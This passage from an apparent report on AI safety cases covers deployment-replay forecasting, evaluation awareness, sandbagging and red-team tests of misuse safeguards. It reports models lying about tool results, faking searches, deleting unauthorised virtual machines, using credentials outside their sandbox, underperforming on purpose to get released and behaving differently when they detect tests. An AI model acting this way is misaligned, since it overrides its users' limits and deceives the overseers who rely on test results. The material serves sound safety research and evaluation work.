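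The method did better when Jones and colleagues forecast whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. The average difference was 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not predict what an agent does. In all the experiments, the deployments were simulated, were at most 1,000 times as large as the test, and used the same kinds of query. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

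In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that this last assumption about queries matters a great deal. They applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They split the error into random noise, the line bending beyond the test data, and rare kinds of input missing from the test set.

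In one experiment, 0.32% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts can't show how a model responds to a kind of attack missing from the test set.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its riskiest test cases better predict its riskiest cases in deployment. When they trained a small model this way, the forecast's squared error fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model has to protect a password. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2. They acknowledge that training on a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, and recommend checking the model with other tests.

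A developer should treat these forecasts mainly as warnings. A forecast of failures soon after release is a good reason to delay. A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence, because the test may have missed the inputs that cause failures. OpenAI's replay of real conversations gives a more realistic mix of inputs, but Eshra and colleagues note that it too loses precision when a behaviour is very rare.

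### When a low rate still allows many harms

An agent can meet its per-session limit and still do a lot of damage. The coding agent could destroy data in up to ten sessions a month without exceeding its limit. At that rate, a customer who runs 1,000 sessions a month would have an 11% chance of at least one loss within a year.

This may be acceptable if each loss is small and the company can compensate the customer. If a single failure could be disastrous, the company has to limit the chance of any failure over the whole period, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n for n sessions. To have a 95% chance of no failure in the 6 million sessions of the first six months, the agent could fail in at most about 1 in 117 million sessions. To show that, the company would need 350 million sessions without a failure, as many as its customers run in 29 years. Littlewood and Strigini show the same effect for aircraft.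 Even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

The average rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Destroying ten databases a month gives about the same failure rate per session as destroying 10,000 in a single hour once every 83 years, but losing 10,000 at once could take down businesses that depend on one another. A faulty update to a popular software package could cause such a loss, and years of sessions without failures would not reveal the risk. The company should therefore limit how many customers one cause can affect, for example by releasing updates to a few customers at a time and stopping all sessions when several fail in the same way.

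## Forecasting behaviour by replaying real conversations

To estimate a failure rate in use, a developer needs a sample of real use, but a new model has no users before its release. OpenAI therefore uses conversations from the previous model. It cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this deployment simulation and compares its forecasts with what the models did after release, which is the kind of record that a validated-prediction warrant requires.

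### How the replay works

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from the previous model's recent conversations. It keeps everything up to and including the chosen message, and removes the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in a set-up that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the instructions for the grader, a model that labels each reply. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
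5. After release, the same grader with the same instructions labels the new model's real replies, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

Freezing the instructions matters because a developer could otherwise make a forecast look right by changing what counts as a failure.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed or harmful content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

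The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. GPT-5.4 was public by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

The simulation was compared with two other forecasting methods. One was OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the 20 behaviours. The other was a forecast of no change from the previous model.

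### What the forecasts got right

Across all tracked behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 84% of the time about whether the rate would rise or fall. Among those that both tests covered, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for Challenging Prompts.

The 92% and 54% are 12 and 7 cases out of 13. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism, where it recorded no unsafe answers for any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the older test in 7. The older test's inability to register changes there is a real weakness, but the simulation's advantage rests on very few cases. If smaller changes count too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16.

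The forecast rates were usually close as well. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that roughly preserves their order will score well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

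### What the forecasts got wrong

The simulation did not beat the forecast of no change. For this comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the real outcome. If the forecast rate is p and the grader finds K failures in N real replies, the score is

> −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse. To check for luck, the researchers flipped the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination. About 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real data did (p = 0.66).

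This doesn't prove that the simulation is useless, because a few common behaviours dominate the average. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
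| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which a forecast of no change missed. But it did worse on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. It underestimated this behaviour by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. The simulation's forecast was also too low for 12 of the 20 behaviours, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety case.

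Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better against a forecast of no change on behaviours whose rates changed more. It had the smaller error on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. Developers most want to know about the behaviours that change most, but they can identify them only after release. A forecast of no change is also bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because they changed.

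The evidence for an advantage over Challenging Prompts is also weaker than the headline suggests. The March forecasts, the only ones registered before release, did not significantly beat either rival. The April forecasts seemed to beat Challenging Prompts clearly (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found a mistake that had put Challenging Prompts at a disadvantage. Correcting it raised p to 0.047, and they say this should not count as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes. They also corrected a typing error that had favoured their own method. To their credit, they published all three sets of results.

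### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by having GPT-5.4 also replay its own conversations after release.

Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies in deployment. The new model shows it 10 times per 100,000 when replaying its own conversations, and 8 times when replaying the previous model's. The replay environment accounts for a factor of 4 (40 ÷ 10) and the change in conversations for a factor of 1.25 (10 ÷ 8), so the total error is a factor of 5. The two errors can also partly cancel: if the previous model's conversations had given 20, the total error would have been only a factor of 2.

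For GPT-5.4, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so an imperfect copy of the product could plausibly distort it.

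This is encouraging, since a developer can repair its own software but can't control what users ask. Still, the result comes from one model that closely resembled its predecessor. If a new model has a tool that no earlier model had, the old conversations contain no requests to use it, so even a perfect replay won't include any.

For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but it suggests that developers should replay the most recent conversations available.

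### Finding failures nobody listed

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in this traffic. The researchers' audit later found it in a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. This is weak evidence that an audit would catch other behaviours, because calculator hacking is only one behaviour and a fairly common one.

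The audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 3 in 100,000 replies. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 examples on average, and very rarely fewer than 10. The conclusion also assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least 10 times, which one success can't establish.

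### Whether the model can tell

Replaying real conversations also removes most of the signs that a model could use to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary tests, 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from simulated conversations. Reasoning about how the overseers would judge the work appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in up to 76% of the records from ordinary tests.

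In this experiment, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. A forecast is harder to pass off as real use, because another model wrote the earlier replies and the candidate might notice the change of style. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.4 mentioned being in a test 2.7 times per 100,000 replies when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 times in real use.

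### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is much harder to replay because its next step depends on files, databases and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI instead has a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to pick the real ending from a pair, one real and one simulated. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%.

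An ending that looks real to a model could still give the wrong failure rate. To check this more directly, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own sessions, and OpenAI reports that the rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". These sessions were a favourable sample because OpenAI had the complete code for each. The coding company would also have to reconstruct its customers' databases and cloud accounts.

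OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a more practical success. The replay indicated that seriously unwanted actions would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others, ended their running processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. The coding company has promised to keep this kind of failure rare.

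### Using public conversations

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. With WildChat, the method correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Replaying real conversations works much less well for forecasting the behaviour of agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely connected to agent work. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

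Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. Their ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, on the 11 models that appeared in both. The agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure ordinary quality problems, such as making things up. They also acknowledge that the judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models.

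### Checking forecasts after release

The method's main advantage is that anyone with the data can check the forecasts later, but OpenAI has struggled to keep its forecasts checkable. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts in April and called the method "still experimental". By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. It says it will prioritise such checks in future system cards.

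The change shows how much a rate depends on how a developer measures it. In April, OpenAI forecast that about 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment policy. In July, it forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol but reported no significant difference between the two models on harassment, so most of the drop probably comes from the measurement. Only the July forecast would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000.

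The July version seems more accurate. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, although several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. This check tests only the replay environment, not how well the simulation predicts a new model's rates.

A matching forecast doesn't show that the grader is right, either. If the grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast will match the measured failure rate, but the real rate will be twice as high. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents against real sessions that people had labelled. The monitor caught 97.6% of the serious cases, of which there were only 21, and 69% of the 63 borderline ones.

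Some graders also read the model's written reasoning, for example to tell a lie from a mistake. This will work less well if the reasoning becomes less informative. Gonzales (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI acknowledges its newest model is harder to monitor this way.

No independent team seems to have repeated the main study. The registered forecasts are public, but nobody outside OpenAI has the conversations needed to check them. For now, the evidence comes from OpenAI assessing its own method on its own product.

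### Whether it can support a limit on rare, severe harm

The published forecasts cover a narrow part of OpenAI's products. Apart from the experiments with staff coding sessions, the study used only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to train on their conversations. It left out business accounts, the API, Codex and any conversation with an attached file. A safety case for any of those would need its own replay.

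In ordinary ChatGPT use, the method could help show that a common failure stays below a set limit. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would misrepresent its work in 281 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 259. If the limit were 1 in 100, the real rate could have been 3.5 times the forecast and still been within the limit.

Replaying conversations can easily miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Reweighting could help, but only for failures that the old conversations can trigger.

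The coding company's limit of 1 in 100,000 is just within the method's range, but the limit applies to whole sessions and the method estimates rates for single replies. If 1 in 100,000 replies went wrong, so would about 1 in 2,000 sessions of 50 replies. Williams and colleagues found no clear benefit from simulating several turns, but their experiments were preliminary. An agent that works overnight can go wrong through a series of steps that each look harmless.

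The company would also need a margin for error. To allow for another 21-fold underestimate, it would have to show a failure rate below 1 in 2.1 million, which would take about 6.3 million replays without a failure. Even then, the replays would provide little evidence of how the model responds to attackers, who will write new prompts for it. OpenAI recommends using the method alongside red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

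## When a model can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can break any of the four warrants. An equivalence argument fails if the same weights in the same configuration behave differently in a test and in use. An upper bound is wrong if the model holds back the ability testers are trying to elicit. A perfect sample of customers' jobs still gives the wrong failure rate if the agent is more careful whenever a project looks artificial. A record of accurate forecasts is weak evidence if the earlier models couldn't recognise the tests and the new one can.

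A model can recognize a test only from clues in its input. According to Infobae, OpenAI's examples include invented data, tools that return inconsistent answers, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. OpenAI says that each generation of models notices such clues more easily. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

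### Why a bigger test doesn't help

Let R be the failure rate when the model believes the situation is real, T the rate when it believes it is in a test, and b the share of test sessions in which it believes so. ("Believes" is shorthand for whatever inside the model makes it treat the two differently.) If the model takes all real use to be real, then

> rate in use = R
> rate in the test = b × T + (1 − b) × R.

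Suppose the coding agent destroys something in 50 of every million sessions that it believes are real, but never does so when it suspects a test. Suppose also that it recognises 90% of test sessions. The test then measures 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5 failures per million sessions, half the company's limit of 10. Customers experience 50 failures per million, five times the limit.

In a test of 3 million sessions, the company would expect about 15 failures, giving a 95% upper limit of roughly 8 per million. The extra testing would make it more confident in a wrong answer. If it knew which 300,000 sessions the agent had taken for real, it could get the right rate by counting failures only in those. But it would need ten times as many sessions and a reliable way to tell what the agent believed.

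Models sometimes suspect a test in real use too. If that happens in a share u of real sessions, the rate in use exceeds the rate in the test by

> (b − u) × (R − T).

The gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use disappears if the model is equally suspicious that it is being tested in both, or if its suspicion doesn't affect what it does. A developer therefore has to measure both how often the model recognises a test and how much that changes its behaviour.

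T can also be higher than R. In OpenAI's comparison of a safety test with real Codex sessions, models respected warnings less often in the test. Their success rate depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

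### Three ways to measure awareness

The simplest method is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and count how often they mention a test. In the Codex comparison, the six models mentioned a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real sessions. This method misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down.

A tester can instead ask the model whether a transcript comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. They report the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 0.5. It ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family, the newest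 model scored highest.

These scores measure how well a model can tell a test from real use when asked, and it may never do so unprompted. Asking may also bias the model towards calling some transcripts tests. The method assumes that the model answers honestly, and nobody has tested that assumption.

The third method measures the model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. They used the average difference in each model's internal activity to score how test-like other prompts were. At each model's best layer, the chance that a benchmark question scored as more test-like than a real chat was above 0.7. But the scores may reflect differences in subject or style, since honesty questions don't read like ordinary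 chats.

At least 93.9% of each model's answers to those honesty questions showed no stated awareness, and the correlation between the internal and stated measures stayed below 0.19. The correlation was low partly because stated awareness was so rare. When only 6% of answers contain any sign of awareness, even a measure that ranked all of those answers above the rest would reach a correlation of only about 0.41.

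*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal signals alone indicated awareness of being tested in 6.5% of the model's turns, its words alone in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. Someone who read only the output would have missed most of these turns, while the internal method missed most of the turns in which the model openly said it might be in a test.

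### How awareness grows in training

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how often o3's output described its situation as an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They tracked this rate during part of o3's reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good results. This part was meant to improve capability and came before any safety training. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% even though the training included no alignment tests, so a developer can't prevent test awareness just by keeping safety tests out of the training data. On capability tests, the rate stayed at zero.

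A follow-up paper, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), examined a broader habit it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody will score or monitor a task, beyond the content of the task itself. Metagaming increased on both capability and alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one scenario metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

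They also compared o3 late in its capability training with the version that OpenAI released after alignment training:

| Scenario | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot complete a coding task and may falsely claim that it has | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| The model learns that a high test score will block its release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| The model has a reason to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

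The result in the last row may be a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for the right reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about the test.

Metagaming was far rarer in real traffic, with confirmed cases in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. The models and methods differ, so the exact ratio of b to u means little, but b was clearly much larger.

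### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model's awareness that it is being tested does not make the result misleading if the model would behave the same way without that awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that mentioning a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. In one of the o3 scenarios, reasoning about oversight increased during training while the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

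Correlations like these can't show whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, because the tests it recognises may differ in other ways from those it doesn't. Anthropic therefore finds the internal activity associated with being in a test, suppresses it while the model repeats the test, and compares the results. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the outcome for that model: "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts.

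Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse when it thinks the situation is real. Or it may use the same suspicion to spot misuse by real users, in which case suppressing that suspicion removes a protection that also works in deployment. The modest size of the effect is not very reassuring, because the suppression reduced the model's unstated awareness of being tested less than its stated awareness.

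Some evidence suggests that the technique can work. Hua and colleagues, also cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting the model's internal activity made it behave in tests as it did with real users. However, the researchers knew what to look for because they had trained the behaviour in, and a developer with an ordinary model does not have that knowledge.

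An easier experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (LessWrong, 2026), peralice added a line to a task with a tempting shortcut, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1, whose rate was 57% without it and 53% with it.

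This is a quick, tentative result from a single task, which peralice chose because it had looked the most revealing in earlier work. The line may also have acted as a hint to behave well. Still, if Fable 5.2 recognised every test without being told, a developer would measure a rate of about 7% when the true rate was at least 34%, and possibly higher because the model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line.

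### Recent system cards

Anthropic's system cards have expressed increasing concern over 2026 about models' awareness of being tested. The Opus 4.8 card describes "only modest behavioral effects" from this awareness and from reasoning about grading. The Mythos 5 card, from June, calls the rates of both "significant, and not always verbalized".

Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, came out in November. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the main figure in the model's system card is that internal signals linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card hardly estimates whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without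 that estimate a reader can't work out how much the model's behavior in tests differs from its behavior in real use.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox (the sealed area it was supposed to stay in) in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Some of that drop could come from Mythos 5.2 being better at spotting tests. But test awareness can't easily explain all of it, because Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% on the sandbox test with almost the same awareness figure as Mythos 5.1.

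Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being tested so often. This was probably the right decision, because a developer could have cited a favourable assessment in its safety case without mentioning the evaluator's doubts.

### Deliberate underperformance

Test awareness is a particular problem for inability arguments because a model that recognizes a dangerous-capability test might fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose the limit is 50% and a model can solve 60% of the test tasks. If it deliberately fails one in five of the tasks it can solve, it scores 48%, and the developer reports that it is below the limit.

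The best evidence in these studies comes from the o3 scenario in which a high score would block the model's release. The released version of o3 underperformed in 10.8% of runs without being told to. In a reversed version, where a low score would block release, reasoning about the test did not increase during training, so the incentive seems to matter. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 system cards* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex also occasionally underperformed on purpose.

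None of this shows that a current model has hidden a dangerous ability in a real pre-release test. The o3 scenario includes an explicit statement of the consequences of a high score. An ordinary capability test does not, but a model might infer them. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats it as possible that a model would underperform to improve its chances of release, to reduce monitoring, or because a person told it to.

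Fine-tuning helps against weak elicitation, and it may also bring out an ability that a model is holding back, which is called sandbagging. The developer can't be sure that fine-tuning has recovered the full ability, so a safety case should include how the testers looked for sandbagging as well as the score they got.

Recognising a test can also inflate a model's capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and obtained the answers. For an inability argument, this error is on the safe side because it overstates what the model can do.

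### Does uncertainty make a model behave?

If a model can't tell whether a situation is real, it has a reason to behave well everywhere, since any misbehaviour might be in a test. Suppose a misaligned model gains G from misbehaving in real use and loses L if it misbehaves in a test. If it thinks the chance of a test is q, misbehaving pays only when

> (1 − q) × G > q × L.

If a model would lose 99 times as much by misbehaving in a test as it would gain by misbehaving in real use, a 1% chance that it is being tested is enough to remove the incentive to misbehave. On this view, tests only need to be realistic enough to keep the model unsure whether it is being tested.

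The argument fails wherever the model is confident that a situation is real. *Deployment Awareness* makes this point with a formal model, and concludes that recognising real use is a bigger danger than recognising tests. A developer can try to make tests look like real use, but has much less control over whether some real situations are unmistakably real. The scores from Li and colleagues measure how well models distinguish tests from real use on average, not how often a model is nearly certain.

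The model also has to consider, during real use, that it might be in a test. Metagaming is rare in OpenAI's traffic, which suggests that models seldom do this, at least in writing. The sizes of G and L also depend on what the model wants, so a developer who assumes that the loss outweighs the gain is assuming part of what the test was meant to find out.

Many failures don't come from such a calculation. The OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts had misread an instruction, so being unsure whether it was in a test would not have stopped it. Consistent behaviour also isn't necessarily good. Fable 5.1 behaved almost the same whether or not it was told about the test, and it took the shortcut more than half the time.

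A safety case that relies on the model's uncertainty about whether it is being tested is more convincing when the developer also monitors real use, because misbehaviour then has consequences in both settings. Anthropic asks its models to act as if the consequences may be real even when they suspect a test. If a developer could show that its model does this, that would be a better basis for a safety case than the model's uncertainty.

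### What the remedies leave unproved

Developers can make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and gives them realistic infrastructure. This reduces b, but Anthropic admits that its measures of test awareness are imperfect, so it may not know by how much. OpenAI warns that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next, so developers have to repeat the check for every model.

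Using real inputs can make a test harder to recognize. When OpenAI replayed ordinary chats, models mentioned tests about as rarely as in real use. Agents are harder to test this way because a simulated tool can give inconsistent results that reveal the replay. The choice of conversations also affects the measurement. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote the original replies explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed. The effect persisted after another model had rewritten the last nine messages.

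A developer can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by suppressing that awareness internally. If the behavior doesn't change, the result is reassuring only if the suppression worked. The developer could check this on a copy of the model trained to behave differently in tests, as Hua and colleagues did. Training a model not to show signs of awareness is riskier. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that it may teach the model to avoid detection, in which case the developer could no longer measure the awareness but the problem would remain.

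Checks after release measure the failure rate in real use directly, even if the model can tell when it is being tested. The coding company would collect 300,000 real sessions in about nine days. But if the true rate were 50 per million, the agent would destroy a customer's data or shut down a service in about 15 of those sessions. The company should therefore start with a few customers whose data it has backed up, even though the check will take longer.

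## Testing safeguards as part of the deployed system

A system can meet a risk threshold even if its model has a dangerous ability, but the developer then needs a control argument, which relies on safeguards to prevent the harm. This argument covers the whole system, including the filters around the model and the staff who respond when something gets past them. The developer has to test those safeguards and estimate how much harm would occur despite them.

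*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument of this kind for an imaginary AI assistant. Without safeguards, the assistant would meaningfully help a novice cause large-scale harm, where a novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise the expected harm by more than a threshold T.

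The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, and classifiers check the requests and the answers. Identity checks make it hard to open a new account after a ban. The developer pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains the assistant and classifiers on these jailbreaks every 24 hours.

### From red-team time to expected harm

The method turns the time that a red team needs into an estimate of harm:

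1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Red-team members try to get answers. The developer records how long each person spends evading the safeguards and how many requests they get answered.
3. Other testers measure how long it takes to get round a ban. The developer adds that time whenever the system would have banned a red-team member.
4. Experts estimate an attacker's chance of success after a given amount of time, both without the assistant and with an unsafeguarded version. Adding the evasion time gives the chance with safeguards.
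5. Experts also estimate how many attempts novices make each year, how long they will persist and how much damage a success does.

The expected harm per year is

> R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. If an amount of work takes time w and evading the safeguards takes a further E, then

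> p with safeguards (w + E) = p without safeguards (w).

The developer calculates R for the safeguarded assistant, subtracts R for a world without the assistant, and compares the difference with T. (The published formula for a world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unsafeguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.)

In this invented example, novices make 10 attempts a year, and each successful attempt causes $1 billion of damage on average. The red team finds that every day of useful work requires two more days of evading safeguards. An attacker with 90 days therefore gets only as far as they would in 30 days without safeguards.

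| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with the assistant, no safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 270 days | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Expected damage per year | | $13 million | $140 million | $35 million |

The assistant adds $127 million a year to the expected damage without safeguards and $22 million with them. If T is $25 million, the system meets the threshold, even though the model alone would add about five times T.

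### Red teams, attackers and response times

The result depends heavily on how well the red team represents real attackers. Clymer and colleagues want its members to be more skilled than novices on average, have at least the same resources, and earn large payments for success. Members should not own shares in the developer, because they might then want the product to pass. Members may also choose the easiest requests, which a real attacker can't always do.

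These are good precautions, but a red team that is better on average can still miss a serious jailbreak that some attackers find. Suppose 5% of the attackers in the example, spread evenly across the rows, find a jailbreak that removes the delay completely. The expected increase becomes 0.95 × 22 + 0.05 × 127, or about $27 million, which is over the limit. A large number of users may well find a jailbreak that a small red team missed, and they can share it. The developer in the example therefore keeps the red team working after release, and lets it search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them.

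A universal jailbreak, which works on any request, is especially damaging to the calculation. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find such a jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. That is progress, but an attacker who plans to work for months can spend several hours finding one. Novices would probably take longer than AISI's experts, and bans or retraining might soon make the jailbreak useless. The safety case would then depend mostly on bans and retraining.

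The developer also changes the retraining schedule for the red-team test. With only daily updates, a tester with a working jailbreak could get every request answered before the next update, so the developer retrains after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Clymer and colleagues call this conservative because their experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. If a novice could benefit from 20 a day, the deployed safeguards would be weaker than the tested ones.

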